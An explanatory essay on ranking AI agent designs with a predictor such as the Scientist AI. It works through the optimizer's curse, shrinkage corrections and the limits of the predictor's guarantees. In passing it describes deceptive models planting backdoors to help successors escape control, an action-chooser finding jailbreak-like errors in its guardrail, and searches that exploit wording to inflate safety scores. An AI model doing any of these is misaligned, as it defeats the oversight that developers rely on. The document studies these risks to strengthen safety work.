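# Choosing AI agent designs by predicted safety: the optimizer's curse and its remedies

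## Using a predictor to choose an agent design

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions toward a goal with little human direction. Its *design* is the complete set of choices a developer makes before building it, including the training recipe, the objective, the underlying model and the ordinary code around that model. A powerful agent with a bad design might do serious damage before anyone could stop it, so it would help, before building an agent, to have a second AI system predict how likely each possible design is to cause harm.

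This second system is the *predictor*. It receives a statement and returns a probability that the statement is true. People or a program produce a list of designs to compare, called *candidates*. The predictor gives each candidate a probability of serious harm, and the developer builds the one with the lowest probability.

Choosing the design with the best safety rating favors designs that the predictor happens to overrate. This effect, known as the optimizer's curse, can arise even when the predictor has no bias on average.

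### Scores, errors and calibration

Small probabilities are awkward to compare. The numbers 0.001 and 0.01 look like neighbors, although the second means ten times the danger. Log-odds spread them out. If q is the probability of serious harm that the predictor gives for a design, the design's *safety score* is

s = −ln( q / (1 − q) )

where ln is the natural logarithm and q / (1 − q) is the odds of harm. The minus sign makes a higher score mean a safer rating.

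| Probability of serious harm | Safety score |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0 |
| 1 in 10 | 2.2 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8 |

Each extra point divides the odds of harm by about 2.7, and each extra 2.3 points divide them by ten.

A design also has a *true safety*, t, which comes from the same formula with the real probability of harm, p, in place of q. One can think of p as the share of runs that would end in serious harm if the same deployment were repeated many times. Nobody can observe t directly. The *error* is e = s − t, and a positive error means the design looks safer than it is. Suppose the predictor estimates a design's risk at 1 in 1,000 when the real risk is 1 in 100. The score is 6.9, the true safety is 4.6, and the error is 2.3.

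A predictor is *calibrated* if its probabilities match frequencies, so that, for example, about 1% of the statements to which it gives a probability of 1% turn out to be true. A calibrated predictor can still be far off on individual designs. Suppose it gives each of 1,000 designs a 1% chance of causing harm, when 900 of them are practically harmless and the other 100 each carry a 10% risk. About ten of the 1,000 designs will cause harm, or 1%, so the predictor is calibrated on this group, yet its error on each of the 100 risky designs is 2.4. Calibration also depends on the population of questions. A predictor that is calibrated on the questions people ordinarily ask may be far off on the few designs that a long search ranks highest.

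### The Scientist AI proposal

Existing AI models could do the rating, but a developer would then have to trust them. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and the scientific director of the Montréal nonprofit LawZero, said in an interview with the nonprofit 80,000 Hours that companies will probably use their models to design the next ones. He added that a deceptive model could plant backdoors in the code it writes to help its successors escape human control.

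In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (February 2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed an alternative called "Scientist AI", a system that explains the world and answers questions about it without pursuing goals in it. It could speed up scientific research, or serve as a guardrail that checks the actions of other AI agents before they happen. As a research tool, it could also help people build superintelligent AI more safely, a job they consider particularly dangerous to hand to agents. Ranking candidate designs would be about the most direct way to use it for that job.

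"Non-agentic" is a matter of degree in this work. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) splits agency into affordances (what a system is able to do), goal-directedness and intelligence. LawZero wants to limit affordances and goal-directedness while making the system as intelligent as possible.

The 2025 paper deliberately contained no equations. In July 2026, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) gave a formal account of the system's core, called the Predictor. It takes a query (x, y), where y is a statement and x is the context, and returns Q(y | x), its probability that y is true given x. For example, it might return 0.05 for the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 (LawZero, *The Case for Scientist AI*). For a choice among designs, x would describe a design and the setting in which a company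 deploys it, and y would state that the design causes serious harm within, say, ten years. Queries must have bounded length, so for a design with billions of parameters, x has to contain a description instead of the parameters themselves. Two designs with the same description therefore get the same score, even if they would behave very differently.

Unlike a language model's training data, the Predictor's training data go through a preprocessing step that marks nearly every text as a *communication act*, a record that a certain source said a certain thing at a certain time. Only direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements enter as facts. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a company's announcement that its product is safe enters as evidence that the company said so, and the Predictor still has to infer whether the product is safe. A developer's description of its own design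 would presumably need the same treatment.

The Predictor learns from these records to approximate a Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that result from updating a set of starting beliefs on the whole dataset. It can answer a question directly, or it can use a second component, the Explainer, which proposes intermediate statements that bear on the question. The Predictor estimates how likely these statements are to be true, and the system averages its answer over several sets of them. For an agent design, one such statement might be that the agent can earn its training reward by misleading the people who grade it.

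The Predictor must also be "disinterested", which requires that nothing in its training depend on what happens in the world after someone reads its answers. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who predicts that his own team will lose and then throws the match. His prediction is accurate because he can influence the result and has a reason to do so. Training that never rewards a Predictor for the effects of its answers gives it no such reason.

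Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor's answers "honest" if they are calibrated, fair and non-strategic. Such answers come from the starting beliefs, the model class and the data, without regard to the effects of giving them. An honest Predictor can still be wrong if the data are too thin, the starting beliefs are bad, or there is too little computing power to approach the posterior. The whole system is also still a proposal. For example, the preprocessing step has a list of requirements but no finished algorithm.

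### What the guarantees cover

The safety argument concerns the Predictor as a guardrail. The designers specify a harmful event H, and the system withholds an answer if releasing it, rather than staying silent, would raise the predicted log-odds of H by at least a fixed threshold. The same kind of check can govern an agent's actions. In the example in *AI Safety*, an agent proposes to deploy a software patch, and the surrounding system compares the predicted consequences with thresholds that people set beforehand.

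A gate of this kind checks whether one proposal is safe enough. Choosing a design means evaluating hundreds or thousands of proposals and picking the one predicted to be safest, which changes which of the predictor's mistakes matter.

In the main theorem, a Predictor is dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than an agreed limit. The probability of ending up with a dangerous Predictor, at any step of training, is at most C × R. Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors, before training, among those with about the same training loss, and C is the largest factor by which training might increase that share. Bengio and his co-authors argue that both should be small, because the harms they consider require a long series of mistakes in the same direction. Their example is a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot, which would have to misjudge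 100 critical turns in conversations with each of 100 users. If one Predictor in a hundred makes any given one of these misjudgments, and the misjudgments are independent, the chance of all 10,000 is 10 to the power of minus 20,000. They stress that this figure is only an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence.

The same error rate is much more worrying when a developer uses the predictor to choose a design, because a single misjudgment can lead the developer to build an unsafe one. At a rate of one in a hundred, the predictor will misjudge about ten of 1,000 unsafe candidates, and the chance that it misjudges none is roughly 1 in 23,000. The developer is then likely to pick one of those ten, because they rank at the top of the list.

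None of this contradicts the theorem. Bengio and colleagues restrict it to harms that a single mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause, and they exclude harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes. They also exclude adversarial queries, meaning inputs that someone has built to draw out a wrong answer. A search that tries thousands of design descriptions and keeps those that score well can produce much the same thing with nobody hostile involved. They leave the safety of agents built on top of the Predictor to future work. The accuracy argument has a similar limit. The share of queries on which the Predictor is confidently wrong shrinks with training, but some such queries may remain at any finite stage.

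The definition of harm, H, is also a weak point. The paper concedes that a definition able to withstand optimization pressure would "arguably already solve the alignment problem", but argues that none is needed because H affects only the guardrail and the analysis in its setting. That argument does not apply to a developer who ranks designs by their predicted probability of H. Ranking puts optimization pressure on the definition, so designs whose harms fall outside the wording of H can rise to the top even when the predictions are accurate.

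The framework does allow code to select among answers by predicted safety in one limited case. Publishing a forecast can change the outcome, as when a forecast of a market price moves the price, so several different forecasts may each be consistent with the effects of publishing them. The surrounding code may release the one with the lowest predicted probability of harm, provided that the selection rule is explicit and auditable. But the theorem has no term for the number of alternatives the code compared.

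### Agents built from the Predictor

Bengio now wants to turn the Predictor itself into an agent. He described this work in the 80,000 Hours interview, which its host, Rob Wiblin, says took place on April 16, 2026, before the July paper came out. First, the Predictor estimates, for each possible action, the probability that the action achieves both the user's goal and a safety goal. Picking actions with high probabilities already yields an agent.

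It also creates a selection problem, which Bengio recognizes. He said that if a developer trains the action-choosing part separately and it becomes clever enough, it can find actions on which the guardrail gives a wrong answer, much as people find "jailbreaks" that get past a chatbot's safety training. He called the fully adversarial case hopeless, since every neural network makes mistakes. He offered two remedies. The system can estimate how reliable each of its answers is and reject questions on which it is unreliable. The developer can also train both parts together, as a single network, so that the action-choosing part never optimizes hard where the guardrail is uncertain.

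Wiblin asked whether he had proved this mathematically. Bengio replied that the guarantee comes instead from the exponentially small probability that the Predictor, or the agent made from it, will achieve a "challenging and harmful" goal. By this he meant anything that a randomly initialized network could achieve only by extraordinary luck. As he described it, the guarantee covers what the system does of its own accord, but not the case in which people score many candidate designs and build the winner. The proof for the agent version does not appear to be public as of October 2026.

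The remedies only partly apply to choosing an agent design. Joint training is possible when one team controls both the chooser and the guardrail, but candidate designs may come from other teams or other AI systems. The predictor's own uncertainty estimates help when they are higher for the designs it misjudges, but a design wrongly rated as safe with low uncertainty would still pass.

### What a careful chooser does, in order

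The person choosing the design therefore has to add safeguards beyond the Predictor's guarantees. Several of these safeguards work only if they are in place before the first score comes back.

1. Write down what counts as serious harm, over what period and in what use, and how low its probability must be before anyone builds anything. Building none of the candidates has to remain an option, since even a list of terrible designs has a top entry.
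2. Reserve some tests that will play no part in generating, ranking or choosing the candidates.
3. Decide where the candidates come from and how many to compare. Record whether the people or programs that produce them can see the scores. If they can, and adjust their proposals accordingly, the search is harder than the number of candidates suggests.
4. Put the same question about harm to the predictor for every candidate, and keep the scores of the losers. Their spread helps in estimating how inflated the winner's score is.
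5. Correct the scores before comparing them. This can mean moving them toward the average, by more where the predictor is noisier, or replacing each with a value that true safety is unlikely to fall below.
6. Choose, which need not mean taking the single best-rated candidate. A random pick from a well-rated group gives up some predicted safety and is less exposed to the predictor's worst mistakes.
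7. Run the reserved tests on the chosen design and hold the result against the limit from the first step. If the design fails, moving on to the runner-up is a second round of selection, and the tests are no longer fresh for it.

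## Calculating how far the top-rated design is overrated

The optimizer's curse can affect any decision that ranks options by estimated value and takes the top one. Smith and Winkler (2006) proved this and named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

### The proof

Each candidate has a fixed true safety, which the predictor's scores estimate with error. The calculation assumes only that the scores are *unbiased*, meaning that each candidate's score, averaged over the errors the predictor might make, equals its true safety. The winner is the candidate with the highest score. The best candidate is the one with the highest true safety, and it may be a different design.

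1. The winner's score is at least as high as the best candidate's score, because the winner has the highest score on the list.
2. The best candidate's score equals its true safety on average, because the scores are unbiased. So the winner's score is, on average, at least the highest true safety on the list.
3. No candidate is safer than the best one. So the highest true safety is at least the average true safety of the winner.

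Together these give

average score of the winner ≥ highest true safety ≥ average true safety of the winner

The gap between the two ends is the winner's expected error, which Smith and Winkler call the expected disappointment. The chain shows that it cannot be negative. *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?* (Vilkkumaa and Liesiö, 2022) shows that it is positive whenever there is some chance of picking a candidate other than the best. The errors need not follow a bell curve or be independent of one another.

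Ratings can be unbiased for each design without being calibrated, which requires that the average true safety of all designs with the same rating equal that rating.

The winner may still be the right design to build. In *The optimizer's curse*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) stresses that the optimizer may be deciding well, but a naive estimate of the decision's value will be too optimistic. He studied the effect independently in a 2007 paper with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023) note in *Optimizer's Information Criterion* that overfitting in machine learning is closely related. A decision tuned to a sample of data tends to look better on that sample than it does afterwards.

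### Three options, and a correction

In Smith and Winkler's simplest case, three options are all worth exactly zero, and their estimated values are independent and normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment from choosing that option is 85% of a standard deviation. If the options were three equally safe agent designs and the predictor's errors had a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, the prediction for the top-rated design would understate its odds of harm by a factor of about 2.3.

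Equal options are in a sense the worst case, since even perfect estimates could not tell them apart, so Smith and Winkler also tried options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ. The disappointment shrinks as the gap Δ grows. The figures they printed in 2006 were wrong, and after a reader, Tim Nieman, noticed the error, Smith and Winkler (2007) published new ones in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*.

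| Gap Δ | Disappointment as printed in 2006 | Corrected disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

According to the notice, a simulation error caused the mistake. The wrong figures closely match the difference between the highest estimate and the *best* option's true value, which is only the left half of the chain above. They leave out the loss from sometimes picking an inferior option. The old numbers still appear, for instance in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019). Anyone who relies on them will underestimate the problem by more than half at a gap of one standard deviation.

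### The winner's curse in auctions

Oil companies met a version of this effect decades earlier. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, traces the idea to Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at Atlantic Richfield who wrote about bidding for drilling rights in 1971. When several companies estimate the value of the same tract, the one with the highest estimate tends to win the auction. Its estimate is then likely to be too high, even if the companies' estimates are right on average. The winner may pay more than the tract is worth, or it may only make a smaller profit than it expected, which corresponds to the optimizer's curse. Choosing a design involves one predictor rating many designs, rather than many companies valuing one tract, but both processes tend to select the highest estimate.

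The number of competitors matters, but people adjust for it badly. Capen and his colleagues wrote that a bidder who beats two or three rivals may feel fine, while one who beats 50 should feel "ill". In experiments that Thaler describes, John Kagel and Dan Levin found that small groups of bidders typically made a profit. Groups of six or seven lost an average of $0.88 per auction, because people bid more aggressively against more rivals when they should have bid more cautiously. In a related experiment, managers from construction firms who bid for contracts as part of their job did no better than students. A developer comparing 1,000 designs probably cannot rely on intuition either, and needs to calculate how far the top-rated design is overrated.

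### How the effect grows with the number of candidates

The calculation starts with the expected maximum of n independent draws from a normal distribution, measured in standard deviations above the mean.

| Number of draws | Expected maximum |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 |
| 100,000 | 4.38 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 |

For other values of n, *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) gives a few lines of Python that compute the expected distance from the lowest draw to the highest, which is twice the expected maximum. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) approximates the expected maximum for n up to 100 million with a formula that works on a pocket calculator, (0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴.

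The growth is slow because extreme values are rare in a normal distribution. The chance that a draw exceeds x standard deviations falls roughly like exp(−x²/2). The largest of n draws lies near the value that about one draw in n exceeds. At that value, exp(−x²/2) is roughly 1/n, so x grows like √(2 ln n). Going from 1,000 to a million candidates doubles ln n but raises the expected maximum by only half.

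*Gaussian Extreme Values* (Nobel, 2023) gives a related upper limit. If each of n errors is normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the largest averages at most σ√(2 ln n), whether or not the errors are independent. The proof uses the fact that, for any a > 0, exp(a × largest error) is at most the sum of exp(a × error) over all n errors. That sum averages n × exp(a²σ²/2). The average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, so taking logarithms shows that the largest error averages at most (ln n)/a + aσ²/2. Setting a = √(2 ln n)/σ minimizes this expression and gives the limit.

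The chosen design's error cannot exceed the largest error on the list. No matter how a developer picks from 1,000 candidates, the expected error of the pick is at most 3.7 standard deviations, and for a million candidates it is at most 5.3. If the errors have heavier tails than the normal distribution, the expected error can exceed these limits.

### A worked example with 1,000 candidates

Suppose the candidates' true safety is normally distributed with a mean of 4.6 (a 1% chance of serious harm) and a standard deviation of 1. The predictor's errors are also normal, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and are independent of true safety and of each other. The variances add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.

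The highest of 1,000 scores lies on average 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.58 above the mean, at 9.18. That is a rating of about 0.01% harm. But part of those 4.58 points is error. True safety and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average each accounts for half of the winner's lead. In general, if σₜ is the standard deviation of true safety and σₑ that of the errors, then

expected error of the winner = (winner's score − average score) × σₑ² / (σₜ² + σₑ²)

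Here this comes to 4.58 × 1/2 = 2.29. The winner's expected true safety is 6.89, which corresponds to about 0.1% harm, ten times the harm its rating implies.

| Candidates | Winner's average score | Harm at that score | Winner's average true safety | Harm at that true safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.60 | 1% | 4.60 | 1% |
| 10 | 6.78 | 0.11% | 5.69 | 0.34% |
| 100 | 8.15 | 0.03% | 6.37 | 0.17% |
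| 1,000 | 9.18 | 0.01% | 6.89 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 11.48 | 0.001% | 8.04 | 0.03% |

In this example, searching a million candidates instead of 1,000 still cuts the winner's real risk to about a third. But the winner's rating improves much faster, so its error grows with the search. The rating understates the odds of harm by a factor of 3 with ten candidates, 10 with 1,000, and 31 with a million.

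With 1,000 candidates, the winning score averages 9.18, the true safety of the safest design averages 7.84, and the winner's true safety averages 6.89. These averages follow the chain of inequalities in the proof. A perfect predictor would pick the safest design, so prediction noise lowers the chosen design's true safety by about one point on average, in addition to inflating its score.

Averages leave out some of the risk. Suppose the developer set a limit of 0.1% harm beforehand and the winner scores 9.18, which seems to pass with a tenfold margin. Given that score, the design's true safety is normally distributed around 6.89 with a standard deviation of 0.71, so it has only about a one in two chance of meeting the limit and about a 1 in 1,700 chance of being as safe as its rating. The average probability of harm is also slightly higher than the table suggests, at about 0.13% instead of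 0.1%, because falling short of 6.89 raises the probability of harm more than exceeding it by the same amount lowers it.

The winning score varies from one search to the next. Grossmann calculates that the highest of 1,000 standard normal draws lies between 2.68 and 4.05 in 95% of cases. In this example, those scores correspond to ratings of 0.02% and 0.003% harm. A developer should therefore put the actual winning score into the formula rather than the average from the table.

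With a noisier predictor, the top-rated design scores higher but is less safe on average. If the errors have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the best of 1,000 scores averages 11.85, which corresponds to a predicted 0.0007% chance of harm. Only a fifth of its lead over the average design is real, so its expected true safety is 6.05, or about a 0.24% chance of harm. The rating understates the odds of harm by a factor of about 330.

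### Errors that candidates share

The example assumes that the predictor's errors on different designs are independent. In practice, many candidates will have the same underlying model or similar training, and a predictor that misjudges one will probably misjudge the others in the same direction. Smith and Winkler expect the same in business, where estimates for several ways of developing an oil field may all rest on one guess about how much oil there is.

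Shared errors weaken the selection effect. In Smith and Winkler's illustration, two options have equal true value, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the option chosen is then overrated. If the two errors always match, the chosen option is overrated half the time and underrated half the time, so the average disappointment is zero.

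If half of the error variance in the 1,000-candidate example is common to all designs, the winner's expected error falls from 2.29 to 1.32, and its expected true safety rises from 6.89 to 7.25. This is because a common error moves every score equally and so does not change the ranking.

The common error remains, however. It has a standard deviation of 0.71, and about one time in forty it exceeds 1.39, which makes all 1,000 designs look at least four times safer than they are. Comparing the designs with one another cannot reveal this error. Such errors might cancel over many unrelated decisions, but a developer who builds one powerful agent makes only one.

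A common error may also have a nonzero average, which makes the predictor systematically biased. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö consider a case where every estimate is too high by half a standard deviation. With ten equal options, the expected disappointment is 2.04 standard deviations. Selection accounts for 1.54 of that, so removing the bias completely would reduce the disappointment by only about a quarter.

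### Candidates with noisier scores

If all the errors have the same spread, correcting for the optimizer's curse lowers the top-rated design's score but leaves it in first place. The correction can put a different design first when the predictor is less certain about some designs than about others.

Suppose 500 of the 1,000 candidates are familiar designs, whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. The other 500 are unusual designs, whose errors have a standard deviation of 2. True safety is distributed as before in both groups.

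| Group | Best score | Harm at that score | Expected true safety | Harm at that true safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar designs | 8.00 | 0.03% | 7.32 | 0.07% |
| Unusual designs | 11.39 | 0.001% | 5.96 | 0.26% |

An unusual design will almost always get the top rating, and it will be about four times as dangerous as the best-rated familiar one. The developer would then choose the wrong design and also overestimate its safety, so any correction has to be made before the designs are ranked. Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian adjustment, which changes noisier estimates more.

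Removing a predictor's systematic bias can make the choice worse, as an example from Vilkkumaa and Liesiö shows. Ten options vary widely in true value, and their estimates are too high by 2 but otherwise fairly accurate. Ten others vary little in true value, and their estimates have almost no bias but are very noisy. The best option is probably in the accurate group, but the highest estimate is usually in the noisy one. Subtracting the bias moves the accurate group further down the ranking, which lowers the average true value of the chosen option by about 0.40. A developer could make the same mistake by correcting a predictor's known overestimates of well-studied designs while ignoring its noise on unusual ones.

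### Estimating the spread of the errors

The formula for the winner's expected error requires σₑ, which can't be calculated from the scores alone. Scores with a standard deviation of 1.41 could come from a perfect predictor rating designs that really differ that much, or from a noisy predictor rating 1,000 equally safe designs. Similarly, no estimator of the highest true value in a set of options is unbiased in general, and it is hard to pick a good one without knowing something about the distributions (Van Hasselt, 2013, *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*).

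The missing information has to come from designs whose outcomes are known. A developer can use the predictor to score a set of existing agents, then compare the scores with how often the agents caused harm. The predictor's training data must not include these outcomes, or its errors will look too small. The average difference between score and measured safety estimates the error common to the group. The variance of the differences, minus the variance due to measurement noise, estimates σₑ².

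That noise is easy to approximate. An agent that causes harm in 10 of 1,000 test runs has a measured safety of 4.6, with a sampling variance of about one divided by the number of harmful runs, or 0.1. If the differences between predicted and measured safety have a variance of 1.1 across such agents, the predictor's error accounts for about 1.0 of it. With 50 agents, the estimated standard deviation of that error would be accurate to within about 10%.

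Subtracting the error variance from the variance of all the candidates' scores, including those of the rejected designs, gives the variance of true safety. In the main example, the score variance is 2.0 and the error variance is 1.0, so the variance of true safety is 1.0.

This only works for harms that are common enough to count. Observing ten harmful runs from an agent with a risk of 1 in 10,000 takes about 100,000 runs, and nobody can repeat a catastrophe to measure its frequency. A developer would have to measure the errors on milder harms or weaker agents and assume that the errors are similar for the candidate designs. If the candidates are more unusual than the test agents, the estimate of σₑ is probably too low.

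The choice of test agents can also distort the estimate. The designs that the company actually built are past winners, so their errors are not typical. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö simulated 100 decisions in which the estimates had a systematic bias of 0.2 and an error standard deviation of 0.5. An analysis of the winners alone gave 0.45 for both. By that analysis, bias accounted for all of the disappointment, although its true share was 44%.

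They got much closer, with estimates of 0.22 and 0.48, by including the scores of the losing options. Their method, called expectation maximization, starts with a guess about the distributions. It uses that guess to fill in the unknown true values of the losing options, then re-estimates the distributions from the completed data, and repeats these two steps until the estimates barely change.

Vilkkumaa and Liesiö then applied their approach to 5,610 highway projects in California, for which the state usually hired the lowest bidder. The winning bids totaled $24.88 billion and the final costs $27.65 billion. To measure the errors without a selection effect, they used the 131 projects that received only one bid. They attribute 67% of the $2.77 billion overrun to selection and 24% to systematic bias, and their model leaves 9% unexplained. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 49–82% for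 selection and 0–45% for bias.

Those figures assume that the errors on competing bids are independent. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö acknowledge that this assumption can't be checked when each decision reveals the outcome of only one option. Data from decisions that select several options at once would help. Likewise, a developer who tests several designs from the same list can begin to separate the errors the designs share from the errors specific to each.

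## Checking whether a Bayesian predictor already corrects for selection

The calculations so far treated each score as true safety plus an unrelated error. But a good Bayesian predictor's scores already account for how rare very safe designs are, so a design whose description sounds exceptionally safe gets a more moderate score than the description alone would suggest. If the predictor makes this adjustment exactly, the design with the highest score will, on average, be as safe as predicted, however many designs are compared.

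### Why exact posterior means survive selection

Let V be all the information the predictor has, including its training data and the descriptions of all the candidates. The score of design j is its *posterior mean*, E[tⱼ | V], the average of its true safety tⱼ over everything that remains possible given V. The developer builds design k, which has the highest score.

1. Fixing V fixes all the scores, and therefore fixes k.
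2. Given V, the average true safety of the chosen design is E[tₖ | V], which is exactly its score.
3. The expected error given V is therefore zero, and it stays zero after averaging over all possible V.

Vilkkumaa and Liesiö prove this without assuming any particular distribution, and their version holds even if the raw estimates behind the posterior means are systematically biased. The argument doesn't require k to have the highest score, so it works for any selection rule that depends only on V.

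This is consistent with the earlier proof that the winner is overrated, because that proof assumed that the scores are right on average for each level of true safety, and posterior means are not. They underrate exceptionally safe designs and overrate exceptionally dangerous ones. In the 1,000-candidate example, the safest design has an average true safety of 7.84 but an average posterior mean of 6.22. Smith and Winkler call the explanation "proper conditioning", as quoted in a reader's comment under the blog post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. When choosing, the developer knows the estimates but not the true values, so the estimates need to be right on average given what the developer knows.

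Posterior means also lead to better choices, as *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) shows. Under any selection rule, the chosen design's average true safety equals its average posterior mean, so no rule does better on average than always picking the design with the highest posterior mean. Choices improve when the correction changes the ranking, as it does for the familiar and unusual designs compared earlier.

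### The shrinkage factor

With normal distributions, the posterior mean has a simple formula. Suppose true safety has mean m and variance σₜ² across designs, and the errors have mean zero and variance σₑ². By Bayes' rule, after a score of s the probability density of true safety t is proportional to

exp( −(t − m)² / 2σₜ² − (s − t)² / 2σₑ² )

This is another normal curve, so its mean lies at its peak. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives (t − m)/σₜ² = (s − t)/σₑ², and solving for t gives

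posterior mean = m + B × (s − m), where B = σₜ² / (σₜ² + σₑ²)

B is the *shrinkage factor*, the share of a design's lead over the average that remains after the correction. If the scores have a known systematic bias, the developer subtracts it from s first.

In the 1,000-candidate example, B is one half, so the correction raises the top-rated candidate's predicted harm from 0.01% to about 0.1%. The formula doesn't include the number of candidates, but it still corrects more for a longer list, because a longer list produces a higher winning score and shrinking a higher score by half removes more.

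The pull toward the average also occurs with distributions other than the normal. Vaeth (2025) shows that a less precise signal puts the posterior mean closer to the prior mean whenever the prior is symmetric and log-concave and the noise is symmetric with a single peak. Log-concave distributions have tails no heavier than exponential, so the result does not cover a population in which extreme designs are fairly common.

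Before applying the formula, a developer has to check whether the predictor's scores already include the correction, since shrinking them twice would make a good design look worse than it is. The developer can check this using test agents with known outcomes. If agents that score one point higher are also one point safer on average, the scores are behaving like posterior means. With the raw scores in the example, they would be only half a point safer. The raw scores also have a standard deviation of 1.41, compared with 0.71 for exact posterior means.

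A predictor that reports the posterior probability of harm averages over probabilities instead of log-odds. Its probabilities are right on average for the chosen design, but the safety score computed from them slightly understates the design's safety. In the example, the predictor would report a 0.13% probability of harm, which gives a score of 6.64, for a design whose average true safety is 6.89.

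The developer also needs values for m and σₜ. A *hierarchical model* gives them a prior of their own and estimates them from the whole list of scores. Smith and Winkler use one that shrinks each score toward a weighted average of the overall prior mean and the average score on the list. In simulations based on empirical data, Bowen (2022) found that Bayesian methods for ranking and selecting from noisy estimates often outperformed frequentist ones. They gave narrower confidence intervals for the ranks with about the right coverage and selected more candidates at the correct error rates.

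### When the prior is wrong

A nearly flat prior treats all levels of safety as about equally likely. It makes B almost 1, so the posterior means are almost the same as the raw scores, and choosing by raw scores leads to disappointment. This seems to contradict the proof. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* explains that the proof takes an average twice, once using the developer's prior, which determines the scores, and once using the real distribution of designs, which determines what happens afterwards. The two averages cancel only if the prior matches that distribution.

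Suppose a developer assumes that true safety and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1, and shrinks every score halfway toward 4.6. The table gives averages for the best of 1,000 candidates.

| Real spread of true safety | Real spread of errors | Winning score | Harm after correction | Harm at the winner's real average safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9.18 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 8.22 | 0.16% | 0.49% |
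| 0.5 | 1.32 | 9.18 | 0.10% | 0.57% |

If the designs differ only half as much as the developer assumed, the corrected score still understates the odds of harm by a factor of about three. The developer could notice this mistake, because the 1,000 scores would have a standard deviation of 1.12 instead of the expected 1.41. A hierarchical model with the right error variance would detect the smaller spread and shrink the scores further.

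In the last row, the designs differ less than the developer assumed and the errors are larger. These two changes cancel out in the spread of the scores, so the list looks just as the developer expected, but the corrected rating understates the odds of harm by a factor of 5.6. The developer could detect this only by checking the ratings of designs with known outcomes.

People who know little about a population of designs usually give it a prior wider than the real distribution, which can seem suitably modest. Such a prior shrinks the scores too little and leaves more of the optimizer's curse in place, so the chosen design still tends to look safer than it is.

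Using data only from past winners distorts the prior as well as the estimated errors. In Vilkkumaa and Liesiö's simulation of 100 decisions, estimates from such data gave the options' values a mean of 4.01 and a standard deviation of 0.61, when the true figures were 3 and 1. The distorted prior corrects an estimated value of 1 to 1.77, while the right prior corrects it to 1.24. For the strongest options, the two priors give nearly the same corrected values. So a developer who fits a prior only to the agents the company built will be most misled when all the candidates are poor, which is when building nothing matters most.

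For a new kind of agent, there may be no suitable records. Commenters on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* raise this objection. One finds it unclear which prior to use, and another complains that the adjustment only turns one set of estimates into another. Suppose one developer thinks the average design on the list carries a 1% risk, in line with the average score. A second thinks the average risk is 10% and that the predictor overrates this whole class of designs by 2.4 points. Both halve the winner's lead of 4.58 points. The first then estimates the winner's risk at 0.1% and the second at 1.1%, and the 1,000 scores fit both views equally well.

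The objection is right about the level of risk but weaker against the ranking. The two developers would pick the same design, because they disagree only about something that affects every candidate equally. To use shrinkage, they must also state their assumptions as numbers, and each can report how the answer changes under the other's prior. If the design meets the limit under one reasonable prior but not another, the case for building it depends more on the prior than on the predictor.

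### The Predictor, the ideal posterior and the real world

A predictor that learns from data has its own prior and can only approximate the posterior that follows from that prior. Bengio and colleagues use separate symbols for the predictor's output, the posterior it approximates and the truth.

| Symbol | Meaning | For a candidate design |
|---|---|---|
| P* | The unknown real distribution | The real probability of harm |
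| Pₙ | The exact posterior after n training records | The best estimate from the prior and the data |
| Q | The trained Predictor | The number the developer sees |

The error in a design's score is the sum of two errors. The first is the approximation error between Q and Pₙ, which more computing reduces. The second is the error between Pₙ and P*, which even perfect reasoning from the same data would make, so reducing it takes more informative data.

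The posterior-mean argument deals with the second error if the prior is right, but it doesn't apply to the first. A developer who ranks designs by Q also selects for favorable approximation errors, so the optimizer's curse returns on a smaller scale. Suppose exact posterior means have a standard deviation of 0.71 across the candidates, as in the example, and Q adds a fairly small independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest of 1,000 scores then averages 7.40, which corresponds to 0.06% harm. On average, a third of that score's lead over the mean is approximation error, so the expected true safety is 6.47, or about 0.16% harm. The score therefore understates the odds of harm by a factor of 2.5.

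Approximation errors can also depend on wording. Bengio and colleagues expect that in practice Q will never be a fully consistent probability distribution, so two descriptions of the same design may get different scores. If a program submits ten descriptions of one design and keeps the highest score, independent errors of 0.5 raise the rating by 0.77 points on average, which cuts the predicted odds of harm by more than half.

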